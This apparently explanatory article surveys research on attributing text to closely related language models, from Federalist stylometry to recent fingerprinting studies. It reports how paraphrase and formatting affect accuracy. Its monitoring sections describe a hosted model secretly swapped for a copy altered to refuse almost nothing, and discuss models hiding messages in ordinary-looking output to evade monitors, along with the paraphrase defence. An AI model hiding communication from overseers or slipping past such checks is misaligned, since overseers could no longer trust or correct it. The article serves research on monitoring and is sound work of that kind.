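# Telling closely related AI models apart by their writing, and what it means for monitoring

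## What it means to tell two models' writing apart

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it learned in training on a very large body of writing. These probabilities differ between models, and so do the resulting habits, such as how long answers run, which words recur and how often lists appear. Attribution means deciding which model wrote a text from the text alone. The statistical traces that make this possible are called the model's fingerprint. Models from different companies usually have distinct fingerprints. Close relatives, such as two versions of one product or a model and a slightly retrained copy, are harder to tell apart.

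People who monitor AI systems may need to tell closely related models apart, sometimes to trace a harmful or misleading text to its source. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's Behind the Text?* that knowing a machine wrote such a text is often not enough, because an investigation may also have to identify the model and its provider. Developers release new versions frequently, so the investigator may have samples only from an older, related model.

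A customer may also want to know whether a service still runs the model it advertises, since most users reach a model over the internet and cannot inspect it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lists changes a provider can make without telling users: storing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision to save money, adding a watermark, or training the model further. A worse case came to light in November 2026. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an attacker replaced a DeepSeek model hosted by the company Prime Intellect with a copy altered to refuse almost nothing. The company later ran the altered copy on two capability benchmarks, and the scores did not change. The missing refusals would have revealed the swap only to someone who sent requests that the original refuses.

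The remaining reason concerns several copies of a model working together. A monitor, a person or model that reads an AI system's output to catch harmful or deceptive behaviour, relies on the text meaning what it appears to mean. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that models that can hide messages in normal-looking output could undermine such monitoring. A writing style shared only by closely related models seems, at first sight, a natural place to hide those messages.

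### From the Federalist papers to machine authors

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than language models. Its best-known case is the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. The two men had very similar styles. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, recall an earlier count in which Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

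Mosteller and Wallace instead counted function words, the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that hold a sentence together. The rate of a word like "war" depends on the subject of the essay, so it is an unreliable guide to the author. Function words appear at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject, and Gill and Swartz (2011) describe them as indicators of a writer's unconscious preferences. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. In a 2,000-word essay, one would expect about six uses from Hamilton and usually none from Madison.

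One of their methods combines many such words into a single score,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x is the rate of one word in the essay and each w is a weight, chosen so that y tends to come out high for Hamilton and low for Madison. They chose the words and weights on 23 Hamilton papers and 25 Madison papers. Then they tried the score on 25 and 23 further papers whose author they also knew. This second step matters because words picked for separating one set of papers will usually separate fresh papers less well. Their conclusion was that Madison wrote all 12.

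Around 2020 computer scientists began to treat text generators as authors in the same sense. *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classifiers could identify which variant of Grover, a generator of news articles, had written a given text. The best classifier told three sizes of Grover apart with 44% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. Variants that differed only in a sampling setting, which controls how readily the program picks less probable words, were easier to tell apart, with 70% accuracy in one three-way test. Classifiers that ignored word order did about as well as those that used it, so the differences were mostly in the choice of words.

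In the same year Uchendu, Le and colleagues, in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, gave 1,066 news headlines to eight generators and compared the results with the articles journalists had written under those headlines. They posed three problems: whether two texts have the same author, whether a text comes from a human or a machine, and which of the nine authors wrote it, counting the journalists as one. On the last problem their best method reached an average F1 score of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. To check whether the generators had drifted to different subjects, they also tested a classifier built on topics and short word sequences. It reached only 0.38, so subject matter could not explain the result.

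Munir, Batool and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Looking Glass*, traced texts to the original model behind them with 91% to 98% accuracy, in experiments that included fine-tuned descendants, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The task was far harder with a much longer list of candidates. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023), in *From Text to Source*, reached an F1 score of only 17.7% across 44 possible authors, though blind guessing would have given about 2%. Most errors confused members of the same family, typically ones close in size.

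These results are dated, and the high scores in particular are poor evidence about present models. Any classifier could identify XLM, one of the eight generators from 2020, because its sentences averaged more than a hundred words.

### How an attribution experiment works

The basic design has changed little. A researcher chooses a set of candidate models and sends them all the same prompts, so that the subject of a text gives no clue to its author. The researcher labels each output with the model that produced it and converts the text into numerical features, such as word frequencies, counts of headings and commas, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the text's content. The researcher then trains a classifier on some of the labelled texts to learn which features go with which model, and tests it on the rest.

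In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave each model 799 open-ended prompts and classified the answers with logistic regression, which, like the *Federalist* score, uses a weighted sum of features. They split the prompts into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They kept all the answers to a prompt, including edited or paraphrased versions, in the same group. Otherwise the classifier might be tested on a reworded version of an answer it had trained on, and a correct guess would show only that it had recognised that answer.

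An accuracy figure is meaningful only when compared with chance accuracy, the score expected from blind guessing. With *K* equally likely candidates, chance accuracy is 1/*K*, which is 50% for two models and 12.5% for eight. A score of 60% is therefore modest for two models but strong for eight, where it is nearly five times chance. Guessing also strays less from chance accuracy as the number of test texts grows. On 100 independent texts from two models, guessing will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 experiments out of 100. On 1,600 texts, that range narrows to between about 47.5% and 52.5%.

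The candidates also have to be equally common in the test, but they seldom are outside the laboratory. If one model wrote nine tenths of the texts, a classifier that always names that model scores 90% without telling any texts apart. In Uchendu and colleagues' same-author problem, the best F1 score was 0.98 when half the pairs of texts shared an author, and 0.79 when only 11% did. A monitor looking for a rare event, such as a swapped model, is closer to the second situation.

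There is also a ceiling on what any classifier can achieve. Suppose that two models are equally likely to have answered a known prompt, and that they give a text *t* the probabilities P(*t*) and Q(*t*). The best possible accuracy on a single answer is then

½ + ½D, where D = ½ Σ |P(*t*) − Q(*t*)|, summed over all possible texts.

D, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two models give every text the same probability and 1 when no text could come from both. A low classifier score can mean that the models write alike or that the classifier missed a difference, and finding out which requires a better classifier.

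The ceiling applies to single texts, but a monitor often has many from the same source. If a classifier correctly identifies 60% of single texts from each of two models, a majority vote over 101 independent texts will be right about 98% of the time. So a weak fingerprint may be of little use for tracing one anonymous message but enough for checking a service that answers thousands of requests.

Most experiments use a closed candidate list, which assumes that the true author is on it. A standard classifier can only choose from that list, so it will misattribute text from any other model, possibly with high confidence. Ko and colleagues partly relax the assumption by training on one version of each model family and testing whether the classifier can identify the family of later versions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) use no list in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask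 its human or AI author*. They show a text to a leading language model and ask it to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote it.

Someone who suspects that a service has swapped its model can test for a change without naming candidate replacements. Gao and colleagues collect one set of samples from a trusted copy of the original model and another from the service, then test the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. Rejecting it shows that something has changed, but not which model the service now runs.

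### Degrees of relatedness

The difficulty of attribution depends mainly on how much the candidate models have in common. The table runs roughly from unrelated models to identical copies. Most of its examples are models that Modarres and colleagues compared.

| Relation | What the two have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different laboratories | General design and some public training text | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 |
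| Versions or sizes in one model family | Developer, and usually much of the data and method | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion weights |
| Teacher and student | The student learned from the teacher's outputs | Llama 3.1 8B and its smaller student, Minitron 4B |
| A model and its light fine-tune | Nearly everything, apart from a small change to the weights | Qwen3-8B before and after extra training on mathematics problems |
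| Training runs with different random seeds | Data, design and method, but not the final weights | One recipe, run twice from different random starting weights |
| Identical instances | All the weights | Two running copies of one model |

The order is only approximate, because relatedness is not a single quantity. A student and its teacher can come from different companies, so they belong to different families even though one descends from the other. It is also hard to say whether a model and its fine-tune are more closely related than two training runs with different random seeds. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's weights with a small correction added, and Modarres and colleagues vary the strength of that correction to find the point at which the outputs become distinguishable. A seed fixes the random starting weights or the order of the training data. Two runs with different seeds finish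 with quite different weights, although they learned from the same texts in the same way. Only experiments can show which of these pairs writes more alike.

If two copies of a model have the same weights and settings and receive the same input, they give every possible text the same probability. D is then zero, and no classifier can beat chance, however many texts it is given. In practice, one copy may have different instructions or a different earlier conversation, and the Grover experiment showed that a sampling setting alone can leave a trace in the text. A classifier that separates two such copies has detected a difference in their settings or input, because their weights are the same.

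### Prisoners, wardens and hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary to anyone who does not know the scheme. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide that it exists. Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, traces the open scientific study of the subject to a problem that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. All their messages pass through the warden, Willy, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan inside harmless-looking letters. Simmons based the problem on a practical case. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each needed to be sure that the other's equipment would report the number of missiles without secretly revealing their location.

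A passive warden reads the letters and decides whether to let them through, while an active warden also alters them to destroy anything hidden in them. Anderson gives the example of American postal censors in the Second World War, who rephrased telegrams as a precaution. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

In the paraphrase defence, a trusted language model rewords each message before passing it on, keeping the meaning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) adds that this model must be too weak to read any content hidden in the original wording, since otherwise it might carry that content over into the new wording.

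The choice of words in a text can contain both a fingerprint and a hidden message, but only the hidden message is deliberate. Anderson compares fingerprints to the "birthmarks" that programmers leave in software, such as the order in which a program stores and retrieves certain values. IBM used this order as evidence in court against firms that had copied its code, though nobody had put it there for that purpose. He also tells a story about Margaret Thatcher, who was apparently so annoyed by leaks from her cabinet that she had ministers' word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words. This spacing also identified a source, but somebody had chosen it and knew how to read it. A watermark in a language model's output is deliberate in the same way, and Modarres and colleagues distinguish such embedded signals from the natural traces they study.

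A message differs from a mark of origin because the sender has to vary the text according to what there is to say, and the receiver has to know the scheme. Anwar and colleagues base their definition of steganography on this second requirement, under which a hidden message gives a receiver who can decode it an advantage over an equally capable reader who cannot. A message can also carry more information. Identifying one author among eight equally likely candidates provides three bits, and a second text from the same author adds nothing, whereas a sender with a working scheme can put something new into every text. Two identical instances have the same fingerprint, so neither can use it to tell the other about something only it has seen.

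## Five chat assistants and four sizes of one model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier can tell language models apart, both between companies and within one model family. All the models date from 2024. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers queried five chat assistants: GPT-4o (ChatGPT below), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They also used the base and instruct forms of four small open models, each with seven to nine billion weights: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A base model has had only its initial training on a large body of text, and continues whatever text it receives. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions.

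The assistants and the instruct models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, while the base models continued passages of web text. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. They split the prompts the same way for every model, so no test prompt had appeared in training. They built the classifier from LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, by adding a final layer with one output for each candidate and fine-tuning the whole model on the labelled texts. It read only the first 512 tokens of each text, a little under 400 words.

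The classifier identified which of the five assistants wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. When it compared two assistants at a time, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The researchers did much worse by eye, with only 60% to 70% accuracy at telling two models apart, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

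Accuracy depended little on the choice of prompts. Classifiers trained on the four instruct models' answers to one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on three other collections, two of which contained conversations with real users. Chance was 25%. The choice of classifier mattered more. BERT, an embedding model from 2018, reached 91.1% on the five assistants but only 66.0% on the four base models, where LLM2vec reached 87.3%. Using BERT alone would have made the base models seem much more alike than they are.

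The method still works on newer models. Ko and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier on texts from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, and it identified the right family 99.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on later versions of those models, which were not in its training data. A classifier therefore needs new training samples whenever a company updates its model.

How easily models can be told apart also depends on the task. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied the code from Sun and colleagues to scientific abstracts that several models had polished. It distinguished pairs of models about 80% to 90% of the time, but four models together only about 60% of the time. The models were probably harder to tell apart on this task because a model that edits an existing abstract has fewer choices to make than one that writes an answer from scratch.

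### Closer relatives

Sun and colleagues then tested the instruct models of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. With all four as candidates, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% by chance. For pairs, where chance is 50%, the results were as follows:

| | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion** | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
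| **14 billion** | | 63.1% | 85.5% |
| **32 billion** | | | 84.8% |

The difference in size does not explain these numbers. The 14-billion and 32-billion models differ in size by a factor of about 2.3, as do the 32-billion and 72-billion models, but the first pair is hard to tell apart and the second is fairly easy. The largest model's writing is distinct from that of all the others. Alibaba may have trained it somewhat differently, or a larger model may have learned different habits from the same material. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

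A classifier's accuracy also sets a lower limit on D, the distance between two models' output probabilities. An accuracy of 63.1% means D is at least 0.26 on average across the prompts, and 85.5% means it is at least 0.71. For the closest pair, one answer is weak evidence, but a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about nine times in ten if errors were independent and equally common.

Closely related models can still be easy to tell apart. The classifier separated the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from the instruct version, which was trained from it, with 96.8% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in subject matter. Elsewhere in the study, base models continued web text and instruct models answered questions, and this pair may also have been given different prompts.

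At the other extreme, the researchers used a single model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and varied only how it chose tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Softmax sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the common variants top-*k* and top-*p* draw only from the more probable ones. The classifier told greedy from softmax answers 59.6% of the time, its best result for any pair of methods. For pairs of the three random methods, it scored between 50.0% and 52.1%, which guessing could reach by luck.

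The researchers also tried five settings of the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Accuracy was 37.9%, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so temperature does leave some trace in the text, though Sun and colleagues call the result only marginally better than chance. The trace is much fainter than the one Tay and colleagues found in 2020 when they varied the sampling of Grover.

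Higher scores than these are possible, because the classifier had only the text. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so anyone who has the weights and the prompt can generate that answer again and compare. The 63.1% score for the two middle sizes of Qwen2.5 is not far above the score for telling apart two sampling methods in one unchanged model. Sampling cannot explain the Qwen result, since all the instruct models used greedy decoding, but a monitor who does not control the settings could mistake a change of settings for a change of model.

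### Words, letters and layout

To find which features of the writing distinguish the models, the researchers altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They removed punctuation, formatting and other special characters, leaving only words. They then shuffled those words, and in a separate test they scrambled the letters. Finally, they kept only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and numbered lists, and replaced the text with placeholders.

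| What the classifier saw | Five assistants | Four instruct models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| *Chance* | *20%* | *25%* | *25%* |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar, argument and the order of ideas, yet the assistants' classifier scored only about six points lower. Most of the signal must therefore be in which words a model uses and how often. Scrambling the letters also destroys the words, and this removed most of the signal. The models use letters at almost identical rates. The remaining performance above chance may have come from the length of the answers, which scrambling doesn't change.

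Some of the words that distinguish the assistants are the same small ones that Mosteller and Wallace counted in the *Federalist* papers. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four assistants. Others are stock phrases, such as "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude, which often began by referring back to the text in the prompt. A plain logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases identified the right assistant 85.5% of the time. Openings are especially informative. A classifier that saw only the first token was right about half the time, and text beyond 256 tokens added little.

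Formatting alone was enough to tell the chat assistants apart with 73.1% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to put headings over its answers and bold the key point of each list item, while Claude used simple lists. Formatting was far less useful for the base models, which write mostly plain text.

The two kinds of evidence overlap heavily, so removing one reduces attribution accuracy only a little. When asked to answer in plain text with no lists or bold type, the four instruct models complied, and accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. It was 93.0% when they were asked instead for a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

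### What rewriting removed

All of those changes kept the model's own words or only reordered them. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in one paragraph. For the five assistants, accuracy in this test was 97.8% on the original answers, 91.4% after paraphrase, 91.8% after translation and 58.1% after summary. A summary discards most of the wording and layout, but accuracy on the summaries was still nearly three times the chance level. The assistants evidently differ in what they mention as well as in how they phrase it.

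The classifiers in these tests learned to recognise assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from 10,000 answers by each one, all reworded by GPT-4o mini. To train a classifier this way, an investigator must know which model did the rewriting, or at least have a similar one, and be able to run many texts whose source is known through it. Sun and colleagues did not report how well a classifier trained on the original wording would recognise a paraphrase, and there is no reason to expect it to do as well.

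Sun and colleagues concluded that meaning matters more than exact word choice for identifying a model. The paraphrase test is weak support for this, because they also found that paraphrasing left the formatting largely unchanged. In their example, ChatGPT offers eleven numbered suggestions for coping with loneliness, and the paraphrase keeps all eleven in the same order, each still with its heading in bold. The wording changes little too, with "several strategies that might help" becoming "various strategies that may help". Since formatting alone identifies an assistant 73.1% of the time, some of the 91.4% accuracy on paraphrased text probably comes from layout that the paraphraser didn't change.

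The base models are a cleaner test of wording because their text had little formatting to preserve. Paraphrasing it lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 71.7%. Modarres and colleagues, who stripped the formatting from paraphrased answers, also found larger losses in accuracy when telling unrelated instruction-following models apart.

The choice of rewriter had a modest effect on accuracy after paraphrase and translation, and a larger one after summary. When Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights rewrote the text, accuracy on the assistants was 92.6% after paraphrase, 94.3% after translation and 71.5% after summary. The same appendix gives 93.6%, 93.9% and 63.7% for GPT-4o mini, which are a little higher than the figures in the main text, and does not explain the difference. The drop in accuracy after summary is therefore uncertain by at least several points.

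Sun and colleagues rewrote the answers of the assistants, the instruct models and the base models, but not those of the four Qwen2.5 sizes. In each group they rewrote, every candidate came from a different developer, so the 91.4% can't be assumed to hold for close relatives. Accuracy on the two middle sizes of Qwen2.5 was only 13 points above chance before any rewriting, and a loss like the one among the base models would erase that margin.

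### Where a fingerprint comes from

A model's habits could come from its design and initial training, or from the texts it learned from later. Sun and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these possibilities.

In one experiment, they trained the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had generated. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. (The score for the four sizes of Qwen2.5 was also 59.8%, by coincidence, but chance here is 50%, not 25%.) This made the two models harder to tell apart than the closest pair of Qwen2.5 models.

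The other experiment reversed the arrangement. The researchers trained two copies of one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one on answers from Llama's instruct model and the other on answers from Gemma's. The classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

The results suggest that a fingerprint comes mostly from the texts a model learned from last, and much less from the weights it started with. The classifier had the most trouble telling apart the base versions of Llama and Qwen, with 81.7% accuracy, but it separated their instruct versions with 97.8% accuracy. This is consistent with later training having made their writing more distinct, though the comparison is rough because the base and instruct models had different prompts and sampling settings. Later training could also explain why sizes of one family write alike, if their developer tuned them on much the same material.

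The starting weights do seem to have some effect on a model's writing. The two models that had learned from ChatGPT's dialogues could still be told apart with 59.8% accuracy on 2,000 test answers, where guessing would rarely score above about 52%. The experiments were also narrow, using only small models and one form of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Companies also train their assistants in other ways, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, and that could shape a fingerprint differently. In the published version, Sun and colleagues list how training produces these habits as an open question.

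The 98.9% shows that the two students wrote differently from each other, not that each wrote like its teacher. Establishing that would require training a classifier on the teachers' writing and testing it on the students'. Ko and colleagues later did something close to this with publicly available distilled models.

Sun and colleagues tried something similar with finished products. They added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text, to the five assistants. Then they left out one of the six at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it assign the missing model's answers to one of those five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. Shared training text is one possible reason, but the test can't establish this, because the classifier had to choose among models that hadn't written the answers. The test also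 can't show whether one of two similar models learned from the other, and which one, or whether both learned from a common source. When investigators find ChatGPT's fingerprint in a text, the text may come from ChatGPT or from another company's model that learned from ChatGPT's answers.

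## Nineteen models compared as their differences shrink

In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing hides the differences between close relatives, which Sun and colleagues had not done. They used nine pairs of related models. They also compared other relatives on unaltered text, the closest being a model and a slightly retrained copy of it, and measured separately how much a classifier can learn from layout, grammar, wording and meaning.

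The main set has 19 models from eight families. Four are versions or sizes of Llama, three are sizes of Qwen3, and Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT have two models each. Every model answered the same 799 prompts once, with the same sampling settings. About half the prompts came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, and a quarter from No Robots, a general collection. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the remaining 200, which cover five kinds of task, and the researchers checked them.

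The main classifier was logistic regression, which is much simpler than the language model that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned, and it was trained on only about 640 answers from each model. A small neural network, which can learn from combinations of features, did about equally well, so all figures below from this study are for logistic regression.

### Layout, grammar, wording and meaning

The layout evidence consists of 25 measurements, including the number of words, headings, list items and commas in an answer, and how often it repeats a sequence of two or three words. The wording evidence is the frequency of up to 5,000 words and word pairs, and of up to 5,000 strings of three to five characters. The evidence about meaning consists of embeddings of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model.

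The grammar evidence combines 17 measurements, such as vocabulary variety and the share of pronouns, with the frequencies of short sequences of parts of speech (for example, an article followed by an adjective and a noun). The idea came from *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), which proposed that these sequences would reflect a model's style whatever the topic.

To compare families, Modarres and colleagues took one model from each: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. They then removed possible clues from the answers in three steps, together called surface normalisation. First they cut 15 words from each end of every answer longer than 50 words, and fewer from shorter ones, which removed many stock openings and closings. Next they removed headings, list markers, bold type and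 other formatting. Finally they removed capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis, leaving only words and numbers in their original order.

Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences in the original answers or the whole text. For the whole text, they told it to change the wording and sentence structure throughout, rather than just swap in synonyms, while keeping every fact, roughly the same length and the same broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists. In the last stage, they applied surface normalisation to the paraphrases. They recomputed the features for every version of the text and appear to have trained a new classifier on each, so the classifier tested on paraphrases would also have been trained on them.

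| Version of the answers | Layout | Grammar | Wording | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends cut off | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| One third paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
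| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then normalised | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| *Chance* | *12.5%* | *12.5%* | *12.5%* | *12.5%* | *12.5%* |

Wording alone was almost as informative as all four kinds of evidence together, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that shuffled words still identify a model. The scores for meaning are harder to interpret because the embeddings also reflect the form of the text, as Modarres and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the ends, formatting and punctuation changes the meaning of an answer very little, yet accuracy from the embeddings fell from 66.0% to 50.9%, so part of their accuracy must come from form rather than from what the answers mention.

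Paraphrasing barely affected the layout evidence, because GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep the arrangement and length. This supports the suspicion that layout accounts for some of the accuracy that survived paraphrase in Sun and colleagues' tests. Full paraphrase alone lowered the combined score by 9.5 points, and surface normalisation alone lowered it by 14.4. Together they lowered it by 25.5 points, slightly more than their sum, so they mostly removed different traces. Even after both changes, the classifier picked the right model out of eight more than half the time.

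Modarres and colleagues also subtracted from each embedding the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, leaving how that answer differs from the others. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on the original text, and from 41.9% to 59.4% after paraphrase and normalisation. Much of an embedding describes the subject of the prompt, which doesn't help identify the author. To use this method, an investigator would have to know the prompt and give it to every candidate model, which is seldom possible with an anonymous text.

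### Pairs from the same family

Within a family, the researchers compared two models at a time, so chance accuracy is 50%. These are results for the original answers, using all four kinds of evidence:

| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, two releases | Release | 94.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Product line and release | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Size | 79.4% |
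| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Size | 78.4% |
| Qwen3 14B and 32B | Size | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Generation | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Size | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | Release | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Release | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Size | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Size | 61.4% |

The range is so wide that knowing two models belong to the same family is little help in predicting how similarly they write. Modarres and colleagues observe that differences between generations are often easier to detect than differences in size. The Llama models fit that pattern, but GPT-4.1 and its mini version, which differ in size, are much easier to tell apart than the two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Results for one generation of a family also don't predict results for the next. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter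 models were the hardest pair to separate in Qwen2.5, but they are the easiest of the three Qwen3 pairs in the study.

The two Mistral releases have the same number of weights, yet the classifier confused them only about once in 18 answers. Mistral may have changed the last stage of training between them, which seems to influence a model's fingerprint the most, but nobody has tested this explanation.

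Text from a closed product, such as Claude or GPT, may also contain traces of the software and settings the company uses to serve the model. Modarres and colleagues count these traces as part of the fingerprint. An investigator can use them to identify which product wrote a text, but not to learn about the model's weights.

Scores for close relatives would probably rise with a stronger classifier or more training text. For Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wording alone was slightly more accurate than all four kinds of evidence together, which suggests the classifier had too few examples to use the extra features well. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a logistic regression on embeddings identified the right family for 80.4% of texts but the right individual model for only 49.6%.

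### What paraphrase does to relatives

The paraphrase tests on relatives covered all six pairs of Llama models and three pairs that Modarres and colleagues describe as teacher and student. (The original accuracies come from an appendix and differ from those in the main part of the study by up to almost three points, without explanation. The pair of Llama 3.1 models, for example, scores 62.1% here and 61.4% above.)

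| Pair | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 63.8% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 65.5% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 66.0% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 68.2% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 70.7% | 62.6% | 59.9% |
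| Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

Each comparison used about 1,600 answers, so the classifier's score of 54.7% on the two sizes of Llama 3.1 is probably not luck, but it is almost useless for deciding which model wrote a single text. Paraphrasing alone removed about half of the classifier's margin over chance for this pair, and normalisation removed a little more.

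Modarres and colleagues published no paraphrase results for the Claude, GPT or Gemini pairs. The results for other pairs are a poor basis for guessing them, because pairs with similar starting scores fell by different amounts. The Gemma 2 pair started at 76.9%, close to the 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and fell 14 points after both treatments. The Llama teacher and student started only slightly lower and fell less than nine points.

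Student models can differ greatly in how far they end up from their teachers. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA made both Minitron models. NVIDIA had no access to the data on which Meta and Mistral had trained the teachers. It first trained each teacher a little further on its own data, then removed parts of the network to make a smaller student. Each student learned to match its teacher's next-token probabilities, again on NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA then trained the students to follow instructions, using its own examples and methods.

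The last texts these students learned from were therefore NVIDIA's, which would help explain why they no longer write like the assistants Meta and Mistral released. But although the same procedure produced both students, one is fairly hard to tell from its teacher and the other is almost impossible to confuse with its own. One difference is that the Mistral student was retrained on 380 billion tokens in the matching stage, about four times as many as the Llama student.

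The feature scores suggest another possible cause. Layout evidence alone separated the Mistral pair with 99.4% accuracy, and with 98.4% after surface normalisation. Without formatting and punctuation, that evidence is mainly an answer's length and repetition. Full paraphrase cut the layout score to 73.1%, as would be expected if the student repeated phrases and GPT-4o mini replaced some of the repetitions. Modarres and colleagues list the student only as Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, which could be the base version or the one trained to follow instructions. A base model often rambles or repeats itself when asked a question, so the near-perfect score may have little to do with distillation.

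A student that differs clearly from its teacher may still have inherited some of the teacher's habits. Ko and colleagues report that their method, ATLAS, can identify the teacher from a distilled student's text. It learns the patterns in each candidate's writing, then estimates which candidate would most probably have produced each token. Later training can hide such a relationship, though. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the probabilities of their one-token answers. The documentation for another NVIDIA model describes it as a derivative of Llama 3.3, but by this measure it is closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

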